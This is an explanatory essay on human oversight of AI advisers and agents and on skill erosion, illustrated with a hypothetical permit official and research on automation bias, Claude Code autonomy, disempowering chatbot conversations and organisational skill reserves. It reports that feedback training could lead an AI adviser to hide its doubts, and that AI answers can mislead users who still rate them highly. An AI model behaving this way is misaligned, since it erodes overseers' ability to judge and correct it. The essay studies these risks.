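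Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the program among the people who work on it. If an AI does the reviewing, the programmers will know less about their own software, even if the AI finds every fault. This may not matter much for routine changes, and He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble building on code that others had written with AI than on code written without it. But if the town later wants the software to treat flood-plain applications differently, somebody has to understand the current program well enough to say what should change.

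## When is a person in control only in name?

A programmer who approves code she hasn't understood still has the final say over it, as the permit official does over her Friday list. If they can't tell when to refuse, they have only nominal control. This is hard to see from outside, because a careless signature looks the same as a careful one. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Would the official decide differently if the adviser were wrong?
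2. Can she explain her decision without the adviser?
3. Does she have the time and authority to refuse?
4. Could she do the job if the town withdrew the adviser?

### Testing the official

The town could test her response to wrong advice by taking old files and attaching a recommendation to each at random, either to approve or to refuse. The influence of the advice is then

$$D = P(\text{approves} \mid \text{advised to approve}) - P(\text{approves} \mid \text{advised to refuse})$$

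$D$ is 0 if the advice makes no difference overall and 1 if she follows it whatever the file contains. Suppose she approves 90 per cent of files when the adviser recommends approval and 30 per cent when it recommends refusal. Then $D$ is 0.6, so the advice determines her decision in about six files in ten, assuming it never leads her to do the opposite of what it recommends. It is sensible for a good adviser to influence her in close cases, but $D$ should be near zero for files with an obvious answer, such as a building with no fire exit.

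Her manager could check whether she understands a decision by asking her about it a week later, with the adviser switched off. She might repeat the adviser's reasons, so it would help to ask what change would have led her to approve the workshop. Someone who understands the refusal can say that the workshop would have been fine if the lorries had used the back lane. But understanding a case doesn't guarantee an independent decision, as some of the trainee doctors in the mammogram simulation showed.

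Time is easier to check. If the official has two hours on Friday for 40 permits, she has three minutes for each. If a proper reading takes half an hour, she has time for only four. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). The official's authority may also be hard to use, for example if she must write two pages to overrule the adviser and nothing to agree with it.

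The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, asks whether the person overseeing an AI system could still do the job without it. A town official who uses an AI adviser needn't work as fast without it, but she should be able to reach acceptable decisions. Otherwise the town will find it hard to stop using the adviser, even if a new version is worse, and her power to reject individual recommendations won't help much.

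People will fail for different reasons. An experienced official may be able to explain her decisions and work alone but have only three minutes per file, while her junior colleague might have a whole afternoon and still not know what to look for.

### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

These tests measure the official's ability at one moment, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents reduces that ability over time. An agent in the permit office might search the records, email an applicant and update the register before reporting back. Mitchell and colleagues think someone has to supervise such a system while it works, because nobody can list all its possible failures in advance and checking the final output misses some. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake can also spread through later steps.

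Mitchell and colleagues conclude that when a person supervises an AI agent, "oversight degrades the overseer". The supervisor has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it. It also asks for permission so often that she develops approval fatigue, and it does the work that would have kept her in practice.

They also describe how careless approvals could make the agent worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and may judge agents by how often users disapprove of their actions. Suppose the adviser's supplier counts a recommendation as a success whenever the official signs it unchanged. Late on Friday, she signs the short, confident ones and queries those that list doubts. If the supplier trains the next version on her choices, that version will list fewer doubts, and she will find it even easier to sign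 without reading. Armstrong had a similar worry about the later rounds of Christiano's scheme.

Mitchell and colleagues support some of these claims better than others. Their position paper reviews other people's research and doesn't report a new experiment. That research gives good reason to think that people follow wrong advice and that they lose track of events when they only watch. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues also show some experienced developers using shortcuts to supervise agents.

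The claim that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill is more of an inference. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of other kinds of automation, on users' own reports and on the brain recordings of essay writers, which Stanković and colleagues criticised. A direct test would measure people's unaided performance before and after months of supervising agents, and compare it with that of people who kept doing the work themselves. It would also help to include people who stopped the work altogether. If they lost more skill than the supervisors, the problem would be a lack of practice, and supervising would have preserved some skill.

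The training loop is also an inference, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". They explain why each step could happen but don't document an agent that got worse in this way.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects on people are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise as it goes. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, and that users already report losing focus, though that can happen while people are still adapting.

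Others think better explanations and records of what the agent did would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and increase misplaced trust, and that users rarely study them closely. Better software also doesn't help someone who has been approving requests for six hours or was never qualified to judge them.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability yet, and that current laws and safety frameworks depend on human oversight. They also doubt that training on user ratings will achieve it, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. These are good reasons to keep oversight now, but they don't rule out much more reliable systems later.

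They accept that user ratings could be useful if developers checked them against independent measures of how well people were supervising. They also note that developers are shifting towards feedback from AI systems, and see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct errors. But the same shift could weaken the loop they describe, since a tired official's approvals would then matter less in training.

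### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The number of actions a person approves is a poor measure of how closely they supervise an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks permission for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt it while it works.

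| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. The higher automatic-approval figure is for people who had used the tool about 750 times.

Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt an agent because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. In its view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". If an agent takes 30 steps to process a permit, an official who clicks "approve" 30 times without reading has supervised it less than one who lets it run and then spends ten minutes on the two steps that could cause harm.

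But the study doesn't show that the experienced users were supervising well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users didn't intervene much more often than new users, and they left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Only 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct Claude or give it missing technical context, and another 17 per cent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users also set longer tasks, they had more time to interrupt each turn. People who use a tool 750 times may also have differed from other users from the start.

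Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have had less to correct, or they may have been paying less attention. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many errors the staff missed, as with the official's falling number of corrections.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This could help a supervisor who can't watch everything, but she would then rely on the agent to notice its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

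### Handing over beliefs and values

People can also lose control in a conversation with an AI system that never acts on its own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this "situational disempowerment".

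In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her to rank economic needs above the environment. Or she might understand the facts and know what she values, but run short of time and submit an AI-drafted comment that doesn't express her view. She could be disempowered in any of these ways without losing a skill.

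Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still understand her situation and act on her values. The loss matters if she needed the skill to understand her situation, judge what she cared about or act on her values. By this standard, the official could safely forget how to format a letter, but probably not how to read a site plan.

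To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to screen and rate the conversations instead of reading them. The main model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how often this model found a severe risk and how often it found signs that the harm had happened.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
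|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

A severe risk to someone's beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with such a risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those about software development.

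Sharma and colleagues probably undercounted actual harm, because they saw each conversation separately and would miss anyone who sent an AI-written message and later regretted it without telling Claude. Their method may also miss much of what could go wrong in the permit office, because an official who asks for a recommendation and then signs it can leave a record that looks like ordinary technical help.

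To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that people had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. Users may therefore object once they recognise a problem, but they can be pleased with an answer that misleads them. Because people chose whether to leave a rating, and rated whole conversations, the results don't show that users would have liked a better answer less.

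Training a model directly on such ratings might encourage the behaviour that Mitchell and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers often use such models to guide training, so this test is closer to actual practice. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. The chosen answers were neither much more nor much less disempowering than the original ones. This is some evidence that training with this model wouldn't strongly encourage disempowering answers, but the model didn't do much to prevent them either.

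### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of "high-risk" systems between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*.

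These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a change that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Building permits don't clearly fit any of the fields Cuatrecasas mentions, so the Act might never impose these duties on the town's adviser.

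If it did, the official would have a legal basis for demanding both training and the authority to refuse. She could argue that "support" includes enough time to read the files. But neither article explicitly requires the town to check whether she notices wrong advice or could decide permits alone, though a regulator might read "competence" to include both abilities. The duty to help her stay aware of automation bias may do little by itself, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias.

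The World Economic Forum piece explains that another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and that regulators don't accept a token human review as a way around this. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. The piece argues that oversight rules should go further and require people to show that they can override the system.

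### When a human reviewer protects the system

A rule requiring human review could do harm if the reviewer can't do the job. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests people mostly can't. The policies can then make a flawed system seem acceptable without fixing it, and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the people supposed to catch them.

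Suppose residents complain that the AI adviser keeps underestimating flood risk. The council can reply that an official reviews every recommendation, and keep using the adviser. If a house floods, the council can point out that the official signed the permit, even though the council gave her only three minutes to read the file. Without the promise of human review, the council might have had to fix the adviser or stop using it.

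Removing the official would not necessarily make things better, since she may still catch some errors and an applicant can ask her to reconsider. Green wants to move the main responsibility to the institution. Before a public agency could adopt an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned human oversight works, and the public would review that case. The town could provide some of this evidence by testing how many wrong recommendations its officials catch in the time they have on a normal Friday. If they missed most of them, the council could no longer use their review to defend the adviser.

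## Why would an organization let human skill decline while its tools can still fail?

Green wants institutions to show that their human oversight works, but an institution may not know what its own staff can still do. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe that didn't find out what its staff could still do until it had replaced some software. The accountants Lenharo wrote about, who had forgotten routine tasks, probably worked at this firm.

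The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and did other companies' accounts. Part of the work was recording how much value clients' buildings, cars and machinery lost each year. The country's tax rules and accounting rules often give different figures. If nobody keeps track of the differences, they build up for years until their source is hard to find. Accountants learned to handle this mainly through practice.

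In 2008 the firm bought software that calculated the figures and produced a report laid out like the tax form. The software was very reliable, and the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax agency asked about an unclear item, one accountant pasted in the answer that came with the software's report.

The firm did take some precautions. It made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, and the software could show how it had calculated its figures. But outside training was optional for everyone else, the firm never tested anyone's skills, and the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may have encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew they could look something up if they needed to.

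In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that couldn't do this work. The old software hadn't failed, but the managers wanted fewer systems and didn't realise how much their staff depended on it. The accountant in charge of the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of rules, because the accountants hadn't known the software did this for them. The firm called in consultants from the software company, made training compulsory and had its accountants work out the old method from saved spreadsheets. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

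Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organizations often mistakenly assume people's abilities will return after a system is switched off. His paper is conceptual, but the accounting firm is a good example.

The case study is also limited because it relies largely on people's memories, and only four of the 16 interviewees had lost skills themselves. Two of those four had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder cases as well as a more senior colleague had. So part of the problem was probably that some people never developed the skills in the first place.

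Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline mainly by complacency. The software saved time and nothing visibly went wrong, so the managers saw no business reason to enforce training. But managers who fully understand the risk may still decide that practice isn't worth it, so more alert managers would not necessarily have kept their staff in practice.

### What is skill worth while the checker works?

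Gan and Gan model an organization in which people and an automated checker look for the same errors. The managers in the model know that skill fades, and their organization pays for all the harm from errors that get through.

The model uses a standard measure of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of errors the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work the person flags. The function $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(5\%) = -1.645$. If the permit official rejected 90 per cent of files regardless of their contents, she would catch 90 per cent of the errors, but her $d'$ would be zero.

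When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

$$d'^2_{\text{together}} = d'^2_{\text{people}} + d'^2_{\text{checker}}$$

In Gan and Gan's middle example, people working alone detect 50.0 per cent of errors and wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work. Their $d'$ is $0 + 1.645 = 1.645$, and its square is 2.71. The checker adds 6.25, which brings the total to 8.96 and the combined $d'$ to its square root, 2.993. If the people and the checker together still wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, $z$ of their hit rate is $2.993 - 1.645 = 1.348$, so they detect 91.1 per cent of errors.

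The same formula shows why a better checker makes human skill less valuable. The table compares the least and most skilled staff in Gan and Gan's simulation when paired with different checkers. Gan and Gan don't report every combination, but the missing ones can be calculated from their numbers.

| | Little-practised staff detect | Well-practised staff detect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 21.5% | 75.0% | 53.5 points |
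| Weakest checker | 53.2% | 86.8% | 33.6 points |
| Best checker | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6 points |

With the best checker running, well-practised staff catch only about six more errors in every thousand. That benefit may not justify paying for much practice unless the organization expects the checker to fail often or for a long time.

### The best checker leaves the weakest reserve

Skill in the model changes from one period to the next according to

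$$y_{t+1} = q\,y_t + u_t$$

Here $y$ is the part of people's squared $d'$ that comes from training and practice at this task, $q$ is the share of $y$ that people retain each period, and $u$ is what new training and practice add. In the simulation, $q$ is 0.85. The middle organization has a skill level of 2.46, so it must replace the roughly 0.37 it loses each period to stay level. A small amount of training takes few resources. Practice takes more, because people have to do by hand what the automated system does faster.

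Gan and Gan simulate three organizations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each chooses the practice and training that minimise its expected costs, including the harm from missed errors. After the checkers have worked for a long period, all three fail.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
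|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Going from the weakest checker to the best raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. People with no training in the task would detect 12.6 per cent. The organization with the best checker starts rebuilding skill immediately, so after ten periods it is only about 6 percentage points behind the one with the weakest.

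These results are simulated, with numbers chosen to illustrate the argument. Gan and Gan also compare three separate organizations, not one organization before and after an upgrade.

The managers with the best checker chose reasonably by their own standard. Averaged over good and bad periods, their organization misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest checker. During failures, though, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent. A town that wanted the fewest bad permits over twenty years would choose the best checker and accept that its staff would catch fewer errors when the checker failed, but a family buying a house approved during a failure might wish the town had chosen differently.

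### What the result depends on

Several assumptions affect how far detection falls. Staff lose 15 per cent of their skill each period if they don't renew it, but a period has no fixed length, so a town can't use the model to work out whether to worry after a month or after five years. The checkers are completely out of action a fifth of the time, and each failure lasts about eight periods on average. If skill faded more slowly or practice cost less, an organization would probably keep more skill.

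The central assumption is that human skill and the checker can replace each other. Some tools instead make an expert more useful. A scanner that produces detailed images may be worth much more to someone who can interpret them, so a hospital that buys one may have good reason to train its staff. Even within the model, improving a weak checker can make skill more valuable if the organization tolerates very few false alarms.

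Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed. In their model, the organization with the best checker recovers because its managers see the problem and start training people. But if an AI adviser keeps giving confident recommendations after the town's planning rules have changed, the official may not know that anything is wrong. The model also leaves out automation bias, so a real team might do worse than their figures even while the checker works.

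There is little real-world evidence so far on whether organizations behave this way. The Polish colonoscopy study found that doctors detected less without AI, but it couldn't isolate the cause. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, testing the teams regularly without it, and recording how much practice and training each team gets.

### Can the organization retrain people when it needs them?

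Managers might accept having staff with weak backup skills because they expect to train people if the checking tool fails. This works only if the organization can manage without the tool until the training takes effect.

Gan and Gan give a simple example, with a slower loss of skill than in the simulation. Suppose an organization needs a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors without its checker. It loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and new training has no effect until four periods after the failure. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, so it falls short in all of them. To have enough throughout, it must start with

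$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

So on the day the checker fails, the organization needs about 37 per cent more skill than the task requires. The longer training takes, the bigger this reserve has to be. With a delay of twelve periods instead of four, the organization would need to start with about 3.2. It can hold less if trainees are already partway through training, or if people regain skill by doing the work during the failure.

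The accounting firm had almost no expertise in reserve after its most knowledgeable accountant left. It hired outside help, which is a reasonable substitute if the experts are available quickly and haven't lost the same skills themselves.

Some organizations can also wait out a failure. The town might need hardly any reserve if it could stop issuing permits for a month without much harm, but a hospital can't put off its emergency patients. Staff can also be more cautious during a failure and flag more work. In the simulation, staff with the best checker detect 21.5 per cent of errors at the start of the failure if they wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, and 50.6 per cent if they wrongly flag 20 per cent. At the higher rate, the permit office would delay four times as many harmless applications.

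Another option is a rule requiring the organization to keep enough skill to detect, say, half of all errors without the checker. In the simulation, this would add no costs with the two weaker checkers, because those organizations already keep that much skill. With the best checker, it would raise the organization's costs, which include the harm from errors, by about 15 per cent. One advantage of the rule is that nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail, which is hard for a tool that has rarely failed.

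### Finding out with planted errors

An organization can test whether its staff have enough skill by planting errors for them to find, as the permit office could do with its official. Gan and Gan suggest planting the errors in independently verified cases and having staff review some cases with the checker and different ones without it.

The organization should also test the checker alone. In the middle example, the checker alone would detect about 80 per cent of errors and people alone 50 per cent, so together they should detect about 91 per cent. If they detect only 80 per cent together, the people are adding nothing, perhaps because they defer to the checker or miss the same errors it does. Retesting the checker on recent work can also reveal a failure that nobody has noticed.

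If the official spent half an hour on each file, a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would take her 100 hours. The standard error of squared $d'$ would still be about 0.8 in the middle example. That is small enough to distinguish the staff's score of 2.71 from the 8.56 they would need to detect 90 per cent of errors alone, but too large to detect the 0.37 they could lose in one period. The town would do better to combine results from several officials or test them over longer intervals. It would also need records of how much unaided work they do. The 2016 audit found that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to get such records for pilots.

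Planted errors, like software tests, cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. An official who catches every missing fire exit in a test might still not notice that a riverside plan had left out the boatyard families.

### When other people pay for the lost skill

Managers have less reason to maintain staff skill if other people bear the harm from errors. Gan and Gan repeat the calculation for an organization that bears only 30 per cent of that harm. With the middle checker, staff skill falls from 2.46 to 0.57, and when the checker first fails, staff detect 23 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent. A council could be in this position if residents pay for most of the flood damage.

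Learning can also benefit people outside the organization. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when people ignore that benefit. In their model, each person needs general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. The permit official, for example, needs to know how drainage works and what lies under one street. If she investigates why a drain there failed, she can decide the application, and she also learns something that would help other towns. But she gains almost nothing from helping them, so she doesn't consider it when deciding how hard to investigate.

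An AI system that gives her good advice about the street reduces her reason to investigate. Her decision may be better than before, but other towns learn nothing from it. The stock of shared knowledge, $X$, changes according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where $E$ is the total effort people put into learning, $\lambda$ is how much that effort adds to shared knowledge, and $\Sigma^2$ is how quickly the world changes. Shared knowledge goes out of date unless people keep renewing it, much as individual skill fades in Gan and Gan's model.

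The decline can reinforce itself. People with less general knowledge benefit less from studying a particular case, so they make less effort and shared knowledge shrinks further. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this knowledge can eventually disappear, which they call "knowledge collapse". In their model, even excellent advice about a particular case is then useless, because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

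Shared knowledge can die out only if people's effort responds strongly to rewards. The model sets the cost of effort $e$ at $e^{\alpha}/\alpha$, and the response is strong enough only if $\alpha - 1 < \tfrac{1}{4}$. This means roughly that when knowledge is already scarce, a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4 per cent. If people respond less than that, AI advice reduces shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, gives professions with mandatory training as an example of where effort may be less responsive.

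Whether a community loses its shared knowledge also depends on how accurate the AI advice is. With less accurate advice, a community can keep its knowledge if it starts with enough, but loses it if that knowledge falls below a tipping point. Once the advice passes a certain accuracy, every community eventually loses its knowledge, however much it started with. People can therefore be better off in the long run with moderately accurate advice than with very accurate advice.

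These results depend on AI adding little general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI systems that produce some new general knowledge but can't fully replace human learning. With those systems, shared knowledge can still fall a long way, but some always remains.

### How seriously should we take knowledge collapse?

There are some early signs of the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people have become less active on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, because they ask AI instead. There has been a similar decline on Wikipedia for topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But the questions people stopped asking may mostly be ones that others had already answered, in which case little new knowledge would be lost.

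*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to its rewards. This seems the most important objection, because without that number we can't tell whether the model predicts a modest loss or a collapse. The critique also questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this by considering AI systems that can, but their answer weakens as such systems discover more by themselves.

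A tipping point in a model is also not evidence of one in the world. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) presents another model, of human reasoning and knowledge, that has tipping points under some conditions, but it describes irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis and an open question.

The proposed remedies are controversial too. MIT Stone Center describes a temporary ban on AI systems that give this kind of personal advice, to let shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. According to the critique, this is politically infeasible. A government would have to tell patients that their doctor's AI adviser was deliberately less accurate than it could be. Both sides are more positive about making it easier for people to share what they learn. If the official could publish her findings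 about the drain for other towns to see, her effort would help more people, and they would have more reason to make an effort themselves.

### Would a careful organization fall behind?

An organization might want to maintain its people's skills but feel it can't afford to. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that a firm that avoids automation to protect skills may lose out to its competitors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work and take part. As AI systems replace people in these roles, that need weakens, and anyone who keeps people involved at a higher cost risks losing ground to those who don't. People could lose influence this way without anyone intending it, much as the permit office drifted into quiet substitution.

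This argument describes where many separate decisions might lead and doesn't measure how far they have gone. Competition could also favour firms that keep skilled staff, if tools failed often and customers could see which firms coped. But customers can usually compare prices and waiting times more easily than judge how a firm would manage without its software. One of the accounting firm's clients didn't ask how it could trust the figures until the errors had appeared.

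A rule requiring every firm to keep a minimum level of unaided skill would put careful firms at less of a disadvantage, though competitors in countries without the rule could still undercut them. The permit office doesn't compete for customers, but if its permits take three weeks and the next town's take two days, the council will probably ask why its official still spends time deciding files on her own.

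## Is the loss of skill a problem if the tool is reliable?

The council may be right to ask why its official still decides files on her own. If the adviser decides better than she does and almost never fails, applicants wait longer so that she can practise a skill the town no longer needs. Few people today can shoe a horse or find a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off as a result.

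The worry is also old. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (fourth century BC), Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being wise. He was probably right about memory, since few people now learn long poems by heart. But writing let people compare many accounts of the same event or check a long proof line by line. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, people don't generally think literacy made human thinking worse.

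Socrates also complained that a reader can't question a text, because the words stay the same whatever he asks. The official can question her AI adviser, so AI is better than writing in this respect.

### Is a dependable tool part of the mind?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a deeper defence of such tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook serves as Otto's memory, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. If they are right, testing the official with her adviser switched off may be as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook.

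Not every tool qualifies. The essay *Reclaim your extended mind* quotes the four conditions that the notebook meets:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

The official's adviser could easily meet the first two conditions. It meets the third only if she accepts its recommendations without question, which is automation bias if the tool sometimes errs. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because Otto wrote the address down himself, but the official has never considered the adviser's recommendation on a new file until she reads it. Her own notes on earlier permits could therefore count as part of her mind, while a new recommendation is more like a colleague's opinion. Transformer's *No,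 ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* compares a chatbot to an oracle that people consult, and contrasts it with the internet, which can feel like part of the user. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition was essential. Without it, though, it is hard to see why a recommendation would express the official's judgment rather than the supplier's.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that building "hybrid thinking systems" is part of our basic nature. According to New Scientist, he doesn't regard this as good or bad in itself, but he worries that it leaves people vulnerable if online services become unavailable.

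If the theory is right, a tool's failures are also more serious. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which is about AI systems that model a particular person's mind, argues that when a tool is part of someone's thinking, its failure or manipulation can harm them more deeply than a bad recommendation from an ordinary tool. If the adviser were part of the official's mind, a supplier who quietly updated it would be changing how she thinks. The theory is therefore a reason to demand more evidence before trusting the tool.

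### Calculators and freed attention

Calculators are the best-studied example of a tool that people feared would ruin a skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews of classroom research, one of 79 studies (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) and one of 54 (Ellington, 2003). Both found that calculators improved students' skills in calculation and problem solving.

These gains partly depended on how researchers tested the students. In Ellington's review, students clearly did better when they could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, though using calculators had not held them back. Hembree and Dessart found one exception in fourth grade, where average pupils who used calculators heavily seemed to fall behind in basic skills.

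Pupils in these studies generally used calculators alongside ordinary arithmetic lessons, so they still practised. They also still had to decide which sum to do. A recruit who has never decided a file alone, and who finds a recommendation in each one, gets no such practice and doesn't have to work out how to approach the case. The calculator studies are good evidence that a tool can harmlessly take over part of a task while people go on learning the rest.

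The other half of the defence is that people can use the attention they save for something more valuable. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Is AI making us stupid?* They expect people to lose skills that they hand over completely, but think that basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention may be more resilient, because even deliberate training barely changes them. Someone who practises a memory exercise gets better at that exercise and at little else. If lack of practice has equally narrow effects, an official who forgets how to read site plans should still be able to learn other things. Cash and colleagues leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could do wider damage.

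### Go players after AlphaGo

AI can also make people better at the very task it does best. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a former world champion at Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined what happened to professional players afterwards. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021 and used another superhuman program, KataGo, to score each one:

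$$\text{quality} = 100\% - (W_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

Here $W_{\text{AI}}$ is the estimated chance of winning after the program's preferred move, and $W_{\text{human}}$ is the chance after the player's move. A player who always matched the program would score 100 per cent.

The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also left previously played sequences earlier in the game. The first new move in a game improved by about 1.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 for other moves. This shrank the amount by which new moves were worse than the rest from about 0.6 points before AI to about 0.1 points afterwards.

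Players seem to have learned something general about the game, rather than just memorising the program's moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game had reached a sequence that no one had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves, which a memorised sequence would not have helped them do.

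The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game and has no comparison group of professionals who never saw what the programs could do. Shin and colleagues also say they have not established that AI improved play by making players more adventurous. Still, the timing makes it hard to believe that AI had nothing to do with the improvement.

Several features of Go probably made this learning possible. Professionals could study with a program at home but had to compete without it, so they had a strong reason to understand its moves. A program can score any alternative move within seconds, and every game ends in a win or a loss under rules that everyone accepts. The official usually has none of these advantages, and a riverside plan offers almost none.

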